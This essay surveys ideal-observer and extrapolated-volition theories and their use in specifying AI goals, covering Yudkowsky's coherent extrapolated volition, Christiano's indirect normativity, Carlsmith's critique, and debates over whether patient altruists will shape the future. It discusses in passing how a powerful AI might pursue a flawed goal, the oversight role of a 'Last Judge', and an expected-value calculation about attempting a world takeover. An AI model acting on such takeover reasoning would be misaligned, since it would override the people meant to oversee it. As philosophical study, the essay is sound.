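Most people would object to having a few unelected sages decide which laws they live under, but they might object less if the judge were a better-informed version of themselves. Several philosophers have built ethical theories around judges of this kind. Because these judges are hypothetical, they can't be bribed, but we also can't consult them to learn what they would decide.

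In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with divine command theories, because both define morality by how a certain kind of individual would react.

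Railton later proposed a separate judge for each person. On his account, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

Appealing to ideal reflection is attractive partly because it allows people to be wrong about their own values. On the crudest kind of relativism, an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this makes everyone infallible, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless. If the standard is instead the attitudes you would have after ideal reflection, your present attitudes can be mistaken even if there are no moral facts independent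 of what anyone thinks.

These theories are criteria of rightness. To turn one into a decision procedure, somebody has to estimate what the hypothetical judge would conclude and act on that estimate. People do this informally all the time. In one example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, you want revenge on the Capulets, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations would change your mind. In another, you campaign to outlaw green shoes, believing your motive is goodness, but a printout of your emotions would show you a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

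### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied this idea to artificial intelligence. It asked which goal researchers should choose if they knew how to build a system much more intelligent than people and give it a lasting goal. Yudkowsky thought a short list of moral principles would be a disaster even if the system followed it faithfully, because people care about hundreds of things. A system that had learned only ten of them might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

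Yudkowsky's alternative starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes finding out what humanity's volition is and acting on it where people's volitions agree.

Yudkowsky extrapolates from actual people by asking what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. Knowing more would lead Fred to the right box. Thinking faster also includes thinking better, as when someone who has designed an elaborate contraption for reaching a banana would see a simpler way after another week. For the third change, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really out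 of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth change because people form their values by arguing with and imitating one another, which a forecast of what each would think alone in a padded cell would miss.

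The forecast is more trustworthy in some cases than in others, and Yudkowsky gives three rough measures:

- Spread is unpredictability. If you might or might not want a banana tomorrow, and nothing about you today settles which, your volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you now. Fred would accept the point about box B immediately. He might need years of education to accept some other conclusion, and a very distant one would seem to him incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

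People's volitions are coherent on a question when many of them agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. A majority may not be enough. If, after reflection, 60 percent of people would be mildly and confusedly in favour of insect farming and 10 percent would be firmly and clearly against it, the 10 percent could block it under Yudkowsky's rules.

They would find it harder to get a positive programme adopted. Yudkowsky wants the system to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Steering people into one of a thousand possible futures requires more agreement than ruling one out, because it removes the other 999. Spread, muddle and distance should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If there were an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky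 thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The probability alone can't explain this difference. If an 80 percent chance of enormous value justifies protecting cheesecakes, it seems to justify baking more of them too. But people who protect what they have can usually act on the rest of the advice later, once they understand it, whereas destroying something may be irreversible. So the rule makes most sense where waiting does little harm. Applying it also requires some way to measure how much of the future a demand rules out, because even a demand worded as a prohibition, such as "Never leave a possible happy being uncreated", can rule out almost everything.

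### A starting process

Two days after finishing the draft, Yudkowsky demoted these rules. He had come to worry that a system requiring compromise would be almost impossible to improve, since people would have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement. He kept them as possible rules for a pleasant society, but said they belonged in the first version of the system only if they didn't get in the way of replacing it.

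He could be flexible because he offered coherent extrapolated volition only as an "initial dynamic", a process that would first work out which process people would want instead. They might want a constitution, a legislature, a different AI system or none at all. If they wouldn't want anyone to act on their extrapolated volitions, the system should shut itself down. It should also stop, or call a programmer, if people's volitions prove too chaotic to forecast.

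Yudkowsky rejects the apparently more liberal plan of granting each individual's own extrapolated wishes, because it has no way to revise the rules about who counts as an individual or how people may affect each other. A collective process could still decide later to leave everyone to their own wishes. For example, a literal extrapolation of a six-month-old baby's mind might not lead to a human adult, because the baby's parents and genes, rather than its own wishes, direct its growth into one. Programmers who started with individual wishes would permanently decide how to treat babies without meaning to.

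Starting with everyone is also meant to give people less reason to fight over the system. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future, and what advice they would give him. They would want him to look past the errors in his present values and, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, to include everyone. He concludes that he should follow that advice. He admits that the argument works only on people who already suspect they may be wrong.

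Somebody still has to decide whether to switch the system on. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the forecast outcome and approve or veto it. He points out that Americans in 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, including real improvements. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with present-day values might similarly veto a good future because it was strange, but without a judge, nobody would stop a bad one. His general rule is not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. This is a stricter form of the beats-the-default test, and he doesn't say how anyone could apply it to moral judgment.

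### A goal written as mathematics

A programmer couldn't tell from Yudkowsky's description what to write. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal of this kind precisely. He took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them.

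Researchers first collect detailed data about one person's brain. The definition then specifies H, a mathematical model of her, as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains the data. Nobody could carry out this search, but the definition doesn't require anyone to, just as "the largest prime number with a billion digits" refers to a definite number even though no one knows what it is.

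The definition then places H in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and all the time she wants. In the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano suggests that she would probably start by making the environment extremely pleasant. She might also create a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, models of other people, or inhabitants of simulated worlds like Earth. Then she would try to work out what should be done.

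H's final output is a single number, and the AI system's goal is to make that number as high as possible. Although the output of a calculation is fixed, H can simulate the system and the world around it, and make her number depend on what the system does in that simulation. If she wanted a completely different kind of AI system, for example, she could report a high number only if the current system replaced itself with one of that kind.

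The real system only has to reason about how the calculation would come out, without running it, much as someone can bet sensibly on the thousandth digit of pi. Christiano argues that if a system can follow any reasoning that we can, it will avoid whatever we suspect H would judge to be bad, such as torture. A commenter found a gap in this argument. Suppose the definition used a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short scrambled code that nobody can reverse in practice. An unlimited search could still recover the data, so the definition would pick out the same person and the same number. We would still believe that she would condemn torture, because we know whose brain it was, but the system couldn't infer this from the definition. The system therefore has to connect the definition, however precise, with information about real people.

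Christiano claims that his formalisation was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. Yudkowsky's examples of goals that fail this bar include making people smile, which a powerful system might achieve by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Christiano doesn't regard his formalisation as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

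Still, the bar is much lower than beating the default. A goal can meet it because it is safe or because nobody has yet noticed its flaws, and Christiano's readers soon pointed out possible flaws in his. One feared that someone shut in a box for the rest of her life to answer a moral question might go mad or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that she could make herself very comfortable, but the reader thought this was dangerous too, because she might create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the question forever. Another thought it far too hard for one person to organise a productive society of simulated people while keeping their values and her own from drifting. Christiano noted that the person in the box would soon realise she was hypothetical, and might then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

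None of these outcomes is especially likely, but each would leave a powerful system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Relying on one person also brings back a problem that the idealised self was supposed to avoid. We can't tell a farmer who disagrees with H that he is obeying his own better judgment, because H is someone else.

### Whether mistakes would shrink

Neither design has to be right at the start if it can correct itself. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should try to be perfect but don't need to succeed. Bostrom argues more generally, in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), that a design sound enough to recognise its own failings will gradually repair them and end up doing as much good as if it had been perfect from the beginning.

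Self-revision may correct a design's faults only if the design starts close enough to one we would have good reason to want. Let d be the distance between the two, and suppose that each round of revision changes it from d to d²/10. A design that starts at 8 moves to 6.4, then 4.1, 1.7 and 0.3, and soon its faults are negligible. One that starts at 12 moves to 14.4, then 20.7 and 43. The two designs start close together and revise themselves in the same way, but errors shrink below 10 and grow above it.

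The formula is invented, but there is good reason to expect something like it, because the part of the design that looks for faults can itself be faulty. A small fault leaves most of this ability intact, while a large one may make the design mistake faults for virtues and vice versa. So for errors to shrink, the design must still be able to recognise its worst faults, remain able and willing to change them, and remove more error than it introduces. It must also do nothing irreversible before it has finished, which is harder to ensure if it already has a great deal of power.

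Factual mistakes are more likely to meet the first condition than mistaken standards are. If Fred opens the wrong box, he can see that it is empty. But suppose the programmers extrapolate only humans, as Yudkowsky proposes, and let those extrapolated people decide whether chimpanzees get a say in the next round. They will correct the omission if they care enough about animals, but if they would go on ignoring animals because it suits them, they will confirm it, and more rounds of revision by the same people won't help.

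A process can also settle in the wrong place. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that self-approval is easy to produce. Someone who has brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips can also make you approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as life at whichever one we reach is good. A moral realist should mind, since at most one of several conflicting endpoints can be correct. Someone who denies that there are moral facts has the more basic problem of saying what d measures the distance from. If the answer is "what people would want after ideal reflection", we need to know which kind of reflection counts as ideal.

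### Why the ideal judge should matter

Philosophers disagree even about why anyone should care what an idealised judge would think. One natural answer is that her judgments are more likely to be true, just as someone with a working watch and good eyesight is more likely to be right about the time. Enoch argues in *Why idealize?* (2005) that this answer isn't available to people who think the judge's reactions are what make things valuable, because on their view there is no independent fact for her to get right. They need another reason to require that she be well informed and calm rather than ignorant and furious.

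Subjectivists, who think that a person's own attitudes determine what is valuable for her, have a partial reply. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred learned this, he would stop caring about its happiness. It seems fair to say that he never wanted to please a robot, so more information helps him get what he already wanted. David Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch on subjectivist grounds, but Enoch was not satisfied and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

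The reply is good, but it doesn't give idealisers everything they want. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. Learning more facts might not remove either the desire or the wish. Most idealisers would side with the wish, just as Yudkowsky sides with Fred's hope of becoming less hateful. But the wish is also a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority merely because it is about another desire.

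Enoch's challenge is less damaging to someone who is choosing a decision procedure. A realist can give the natural answer that knowledge, time and criticism make people more likely to discover moral truths, as Lohmar argued about philosophers. She would then need evidence for that answer. An anti-realist who already trusts careful thought more than her present feelings can use the procedure herself without explaining why everyone else ought to share that preference.

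### Different reflections, different conclusions

Carlsmith's own objection is that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may lead to different values, and nothing privileges one of them over the others. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something that he can't explain to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be an enormous mistake. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or his values have become alien.

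More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Whether you end up an egoist or an altruist then depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and either way you will be glad of the result. The order in which you read books or meet people might matter too. Since reflection is supposed to determine what your values really are, you can't pick the right kind of reflection by checking which kind preserves them.

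Carlsmith thinks full information, the obvious requirement, leaves too many answers possible, even though someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. If facts can't settle what you should want for its own sake now, more facts won't settle it either, and galaxy Joe will still have to weigh conflicting intuitions and desires. Requirements such as empathy, vivid imagination or freedom from bias narrow the possibilities, but they are value judgments that need justifying themselves.

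You could choose the kind of reflection you now favour, but you may be torn about that, or wrong. Some people would choose a process that fixed their present beliefs forever. You could instead defer to the choice you would make after reflecting, but then you need to know which kind of reflection should come before that choice. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to use the best method to vote on it. Making the process longer doesn't help. If ten copies of you think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could check their work, and a thousand could check the hundred.

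One response is to hope that nearly every sensible kind of reflection leads to the same conclusions, in which case it doesn't matter which one we choose. Deferring may be a safe bet for someone with few firm convictions, who gains a lot if the different reflections agree and loses nothing if they don't, since there was then no right answer to miss. But a person who is deeply committed to preventing suffering might, if the reflections disagree, give up that commitment because of the order in which a hypothetical version of her read some books.

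The more modest response is to accept some disagreement. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, and he thinks nearly all of them may deserve deference from his ignorant actual self. Partial agreement is enough for many decisions. Suppose one idealised version of a legislator would ban insect farms, another would license them strictly, and a third would allow a small pilot scheme. If all three would rank the farming companies' bill last, she has good reason to vote against it, whichever version has the best claim to be her. As with Jane's risotto, she only needs them to agree about the comparison she has to make.

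Carlsmith objects to treating one idealised self as an infallible standard of value, which he distinguishes from looking for a process that is better than the alternatives. His objections are much weaker against a procedure that only has to beat the default. He concludes that hypothetical selves are candidate advisers, and that each person has to decide how far to trust them. He trusts them less as they become harder to understand. Yudkowsky similarly could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a reason he could understand for doing it.

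### Status games

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, worries that the starting point is unstable too. In a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, he suggests that people's fundamental norms leave most of their moral views undetermined, and that their environment determines much of what remains, especially through status games, which are competitions for the respect of one's group. Many people may be playing games that make them want to keep their moral views fixed and protect them from further reflection.

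A legislator whose party treats concern for insects as silly might sincerely think that insects don't matter, and also want never to be the kind of person who takes the question seriously. A procedure that respects this wish will extrapolate her contempt and treat the result as her considered view. If the procedure ignores the wish, its designers have decided that she ought to be more open-minded than she wants to be. Yudkowsky says that the process should count only the desires that people would want it to count, which in her case protects an attitude that reflection might have changed.

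Christiano's imaginary environment would, in a way, remove her from the status game, since no party colleagues are there to laugh at her. But she would bring the attitudes they gave her, and any community she created would soon have its own status games. If Wei Dai is right about how much such games contribute, there may also be no definite answer to what she would have thought without them. Yudkowsky includes social influence on purpose because he thinks it helps make people nicer, but he allows that the process may exclude some kinds of influence as not worth extrapolating. Somebody still has to decide when people are learning from others and when they are performing for them.

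The worry isn't decisive, because plenty of people change their minds against the interests of their group, but it does weaken the hope for agreement. If two societies reward different moral views, and each also rewards people for refusing to reconsider, their members could disagree as much after ideal reflection as they do now. Even if everyone agreed, it might only be because they had all responded to the same social rewards.

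### Postponing metaethics

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any facts make them true. Christiano suggested leaving decision theory to the people in his imagined reflection, and we might hope that they could settle metaethics too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that this approach is attractive because we might teach a system a good method for revising ethical beliefs even if we can't teach it our values, which we wouldn't want it to learn as a fixed set anyway. Wei Dai likes Christiano's design partly because it is more agnostic about metaethics than the alternative he was discussing. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, but says that if one exists, the extrapolated people would find it and the system would act on it.

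This procedure works if moral facts exist and human reflection leads to them. It also works if there are no moral facts but people's reflective judgments largely agree. It fails if there are moral facts that human minds are badly suited to discovering, since everyone might then converge on the same falsehood. If there are no moral facts and people's judgments diverge, the outcome depends on whose reflection the designers choose and how they combine the results. So we can use the procedure without knowing which metaethical theory is true, but how well it works still depends on which one is.

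The designers can't be neutral at the start either, because they have to decide whose minds to extrapolate and which changes count as improvements. Someone who thinks that God's commands determine what is right might include prayer in ideal reflection and exclude clever arguments against faith. The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's example would be appalled to learn that everyone would become an atheist if they knew more and thought faster, and they might take it as proof that the method was corrupt. He could tell them that the choice of method could itself be revised, but the first revision would use his method.

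Designers can therefore postpone most questions of metaethics, but they must answer a few at the start. This is still a gain, because they need only some view about what improves moral thinking, not a complete theory of what moral thinking is about. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that human values are complex and hard to specify, then recommends theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. The same complexity makes it hard to forecast what people would value after reflection, so the method shifts much of the difficulty from the designers to whoever makes the forecast.

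Yudkowsky and Christiano give the job of working out what people would judge after ideal reflection to a future AI system. A legislature that has to vote on insect farms this year can only guess, or let a panel guess. It can't check that guess later, as it could check a prediction of what actual people will think in fifty years.

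## The case for leaving ethical decisions to future human society

Someone who is unsure of her moral views, and hopes that people in the future will have better ones, can delegate, leaving as many ethical decisions as possible to those people, or predict, making decisions now in the way she thinks they would approve of. Only the second option requires her to forecast their opinions. Similarly, a woman can leave her house to her granddaughter without knowing what colour the granddaughter will want the kitchen, but she needs to know that if she wants to paint it for her in advance.

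A legislature that wanted to leave the question of insect farming to future society might pass a rule that expires in thirty years, so that its successors make the permanent decision. This differs from predicting their views and acting on the prediction now, as a legislature might if it banned the farms forever because it expects people in 2100 to regard them with horror.

Legislators who delegate still have to make a moral decision, because the farms will be either open or closed for those thirty years. Suppose allowing the farms loses 10 units of value a year if insects suffer, and banning them loses 1 unit a year if insects don't. Legislators who think there is a one-in-twenty chance that insects suffer should expect to lose 0.5 units a year by allowing the farms and 0.95 by banning them, so they should allow the farms while they wait. If they put the chance at one in five, the expected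 losses are 2 units a year from allowing the farms and 0.8 from banning them, so they should ban them. They still need a view about how bad each mistake would be, but only for thirty years instead of forever.

Predicting what future people will conclude gives a permanent answer today, but the prediction may itself be wrong. Suppose people in 2100 have an 80 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question, and legislators today have a 70 percent chance of forecasting their answer correctly. If these errors are independent, legislators who act on the forecast will be right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The second term is the chance that people in 2100 are wrong and the legislators also misjudge what they will think, which gives the legislators the right answer. Legislators who would be right 60 percent of the time on their own therefore gain only two percentage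 points by following the forecast. If their forecasts were correct only 60 percent of the time, following them would reduce the legislators' accuracy to 56 percent.

### Deciding as future people would approve

In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends trying to predict which decisions will look better in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress, than the ones his peers have trained him to make. He thinks common-sense ethics has a horrible track record. People who trusted their own intuitions and their neighbours' have approved of slavery, lynching and hanging men for homosexuality, and people who trust such intuitions today probably approve of something their descendants will find just as hard to understand. The moral progress could be society's or his own. Some people care more about what future generations would find abhorrent,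 and others about what they themselves would approve of after more thinking and learning.

He looks for principles that seem unlikely to owe their appeal to the conventions of our time, rather than extrapolating trends in public opinion, and he settles on a combination of three ideas. One is systemization, which means deriving moral verdicts from a few principles rather than judging each case by feel. Self-interest, fashion and disgust can all distort intuitions, and a handful of intuitions is easier to examine thoroughly than thousands. Principles could also help with unfamiliar cases, just as most people can guess how a vase will fall off a desk, but someone who knows the law of gravitation can also make predictions about unfamiliar objects.

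Karnofsky's next idea, "thin utilitarianism", is that there are consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms. If saving a child from drowning and giving another child an education are both good, then some number of educations is worth as much as one rescue. Even keeping dust specks out of people's eyes is worth more than saving a life if it helps enough people. Karnofsky relies on work by the economist John Harsanyi, which he takes to show that people who want their ethics to depend on the needs and wants of others, and not on their own preferences, pretty much have to accept some form of utilitarianism. Finally, sentientism holds that anything capable of pleasure and suffering matters morally, whether it is a person, a farm animal or a computer program.

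Together, these ideas offer more guidance on insects than DeGrazia's sturdy norms did. Legislators who accepted them would estimate how likely insects are to suffer and how intensely, multiply these by the number of insects, and compare the result with the value of cheap protein. A one-in-twenty chance of suffering would count for a twentieth as much as certain suffering.

But it is debatable how much of this is a forecast. Karnofsky is interested in what people would approve of after moral progress, but opinion can also change through moral drift, which isn't a response to better reasons. If a dictatorship were about to teach every child to approve of insect farms, it would be accurate to forecast that people will approve of them. This would give nobody a reason to approve now, just as the student in Briggs's example shouldn't believe in God just because her professors are going to persuade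 her. To use the forecast, a person must be able to tell progress from drift, and if she can, she already knows a lot of what she hoped to learn from it.

Karnofsky also points to the record of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people did. This is suggestive, but people may remember Bentham partly because his side won. James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty and women's equality. Karnofsky has reservations about the track record himself and doesn't fully endorse the system. He compromises between it and common sense, and keeps some personal rules, such as not deceiving people, whether or not the system supports them.

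### Christiano's argument

Leaving ethical decisions to future society is reasonable only if there is some reason to expect it to decide well. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, offers a reason that doesn't depend on predicting what that society will think about any particular question.

Christiano starts with two stories about how the future might turn out well. In one, future people look after themselves and bargain with one another. Because their lives have moral value, a world that suits them is a good world. In the other, some future people are altruists with values broadly like his, and they use their influence to make the world better.

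Christiano thinks altruism is much more important. Selfish people might create a pleasant world for themselves, but they have little reason to create large numbers of new people, or to make sure later generations are the sort of people who enjoy life. They might end up with machines that do all the work and feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but get no joy from it. He suspects altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources.

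*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post on the EA Forum, is more optimistic about self-interest. It argues that people are usually lazy and not evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should gradually get rid of it. Insect farming could be an exception, since it appeals as a cheap source of protein. A future with less suffering also isn't necessarily a good one. A lifeless planet contains no suffering, and Christiano thinks an empty universe would be a great waste.

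His own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The people who care most about the long run will eventually have most of the influence over it.
2. People's preferences about the long run are mostly altruistic and open to reflection.
3. If people with different long-run preferences bargain successfully, the result will be only modestly worse, by Christiano's values, than if those values had prevailed everywhere.
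4. So the future will probably be good, by Christiano's values.

Christiano doesn't think competition rewards selfishness, though many people do and would reject the claim about influence for that reason. Suppose he wants to fill the universe with happy people and you want to fill it with copies of yourself. If he spent all his resources on making people happy now, your descendants would take over everything. So he will acquire resources and defend himself, as you will, and spend the resources on happy people later. Natural selection then doesn't favour your goal over his.

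Patient people gain influence over time. Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. Small differences compound. If patient people started with a thousandth of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 3 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 2 percent, they would own about 95 percent of all wealth after a thousand years.

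Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from distant goals, so the animals that spread had immediate drives to eat, fight and breed. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children grow up with values of their own, and a foundation that lasts for generations has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the general population. Machine intelligence could change this if people learn to build systems that plan far ahead and pass on their values intact.

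The claim about altruism depends more on impressions. Christiano observes that people tend to be high-minded when they think about the far future, even when nobody will hold them to account. Most would rather act on the preferences they would have after reflection than lock in hasty ones. Some care most about their own nation or family, but they usually accept some standard of fairness, and wanting one group to flourish isn't so different from wanting people in general to flourish. He admits that most of the people he has observed are academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

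### Good enough without being correct

This argument doesn't imply that future society would find the right answers to ethical questions. Judging by his own values, Christiano expects the result of bargaining to be worse than a world that followed those values completely. He puts the difference at "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

Whether an outcome worth 10 is good enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose Christiano could try to impose his own values on the whole future, and the outcome would be worth 100 if he succeeded and 0 if he failed. Trying would have a higher expected value than leaving things to society if his chance of success were above 10 percent. If society's outcome were 1000 times worse than his own, the chance would only need to be above 0.1 percent. But attempts to take over the world can go very badly. If failure led to a tyranny worth −100, he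 should leave things to society unless his chance of success were above 55 percent.

Christiano has other reasons to be content with society's values. He is less attached to the values he got from his childhood experiences than to those that come from being human. He also wants to support his peers' values out of reciprocity. Both reasons make him more optimistic about a world shaped by humanity's combined preferences.

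Christiano concludes that he should worry less about changing future people's values than about preventing disruptions, though he still thinks spreading altruism faster is worthwhile. This is surprising given the factor of ten. Bentham's Bulldog made a similar guess about how a compromise compares with an optimal world, and considered the gap an enormous loss. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, raising the value of its future from 10 to 11 increases expected value by 0.8. With the value still at 10, the chance of survival would have to rise by 8 percentage points to add as much. So Christiano's conclusion follows only if society's values are much harder to improve than its chance of survival.

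Christiano's estimate depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, so readers with other values can't simply adopt it. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering might expect the same future to be worse than an empty universe, and would have to judge the case for leaving ethical decisions to future society by that standard.

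### Whether patient people will have the influence

One of Christiano's readers pointed out that his argument also depends on people building far-sighted systems with stable values before much more evolution happens, and giving those systems the altruistic values people still have then. It also assumes that the systems can survive alongside competitors whose values aren't stable.

Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it between 50 and 90 percent, because they all want the same outcome and nobody has yet seen an obstacle they can't overcome. He is more confident that natural selection favours patience, which he calls "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". His modest confidence about the transition seems about right, because if each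 of the reader's three assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being true given the others, there is a 51 percent chance that all three are true.

The reader doubted that everyone wants the same outcome, since many AI researchers prefer a jumble of useful tricks to a design with clear long-term goals. Christiano was also confident that competitors who can't reason about the future would be weak in the long run. He thought they could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. But the reader worried that a system with stable values might be too inefficient to compete. For example, a company that made sure every employee shared its founder's ideals might grow too slowly to survive against one that hired anyone competent.

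Competition of this kind could produce what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which the world develops in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be an example. Farming supported more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and eventually nearly everyone farmed. Nobody was in a position to make this choice for humanity, and almost nobody would have made it, because early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers.

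Christiano could reply that a patient hunter-gatherer would also have taken up farming to keep her land, and later spent the surplus on what she cared about. This reply works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. Assadi imagines an uncoordinated civilisation spreading through space, in which anyone who spends resources on anything except reproducing and claiming more territory gradually loses out to those who don't. An altruist there who keeps postponing the creation of happy people may never create them.

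Assadi lists three developments that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless one of them occurs, its probability is at least the probability that none does. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but if each development had an even chance of occurring when the others hadn't, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none occurred. For that chance to be below 1 percent, each would have to be nearly 80 percent likely. But Assadi agrees with Christiano that advanced AI could make values easier to preserve. AI systems don't have to age or die, and if their goals drifted, people might be able to restore an earlier copy.

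In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford (2024) gives another reason to doubt that patient people will have the most influence. Crawford expects longtermists (people who care strongly about the distant future) who share Christiano's values to be hesitant, because they are more sensitive to how much is at stake, know that drastic actions might backfire, and realise that they might reject their present values after more reflection. People who care only about the near term have fewer such worries and can still affect the distant future. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had large long-term effects even if Trump wasn't thinking about them.

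This weakens Christiano's argument less than it seems to. Short-sighted people push the future in many directions, so some of their effects will cancel out, while patient people can keep pushing in one direction for centuries. However, a single irreversible act could determine the future before patient people have had time to shape it. Christiano's claim about influence is therefore plausible for a society that can pass on its values, avoids irreversible mistakes and eventually brings competition under control, but it isn't a reason to expect society to do those things.

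### What the patient people would want

Crawford's more serious objection is that people can care deeply about the future and still have terrible values. Nazis, Maoists, ethnic supremacists and religious fanatics have all had plans for the distant future. If patience gives people influence, patient fanatics will gain it too.

Crawford illustrates this with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of different groups in a population change. If xᵢ is the share of group i, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population, then

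dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average. Suppose longtermists who share Christiano's values start with 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. They will make up 10 percent of the population within five years and 60 percent within ten, and their share will approach 100 percent in the long run.

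Now add a group of fanatics who start with only 0.2 percent but spread at a rate of 1.8. Crawford's equation and starting values give these shares:

| Time | Share Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |

The altruists' share rises at first, peaks at just over 20 percent, and then falls because the fanatics spread faster and replace them. The altruists still spread faster than ordinary people.

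The rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. In another of his examples, ten groups of fanatics start with 9.5 percent of the population each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The altruists start with 5 percent and spread steadily at 1.5. They eventually outnumber the fanatics, whose average rate over a full cycle is 0.92. Real fanatical movements may be more like this, growing rapidly for a decade or two and then collapsing.

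Crawford considers several other replies on Christiano's behalf. Impartial concern for others may be more appealing than fanaticism, at least in peaceful and prosperous times. People who share Christiano's values may be closer to the forefront of technology, reason better about how to achieve their goals, and be more willing to compromise. But fear and crisis make simple ideologies attractive, technology spreads to people with other values, and fanatics are more willing to seize power by force and silence their opponents. Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident about which group will have more influence.

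He also considers the reply that altruists might lock in their values before the fanatics outnumber them. Someone who wants future society to make ethical decisions can't welcome this, because it would prevent later generations from reconsidering anything the altruists got wrong.

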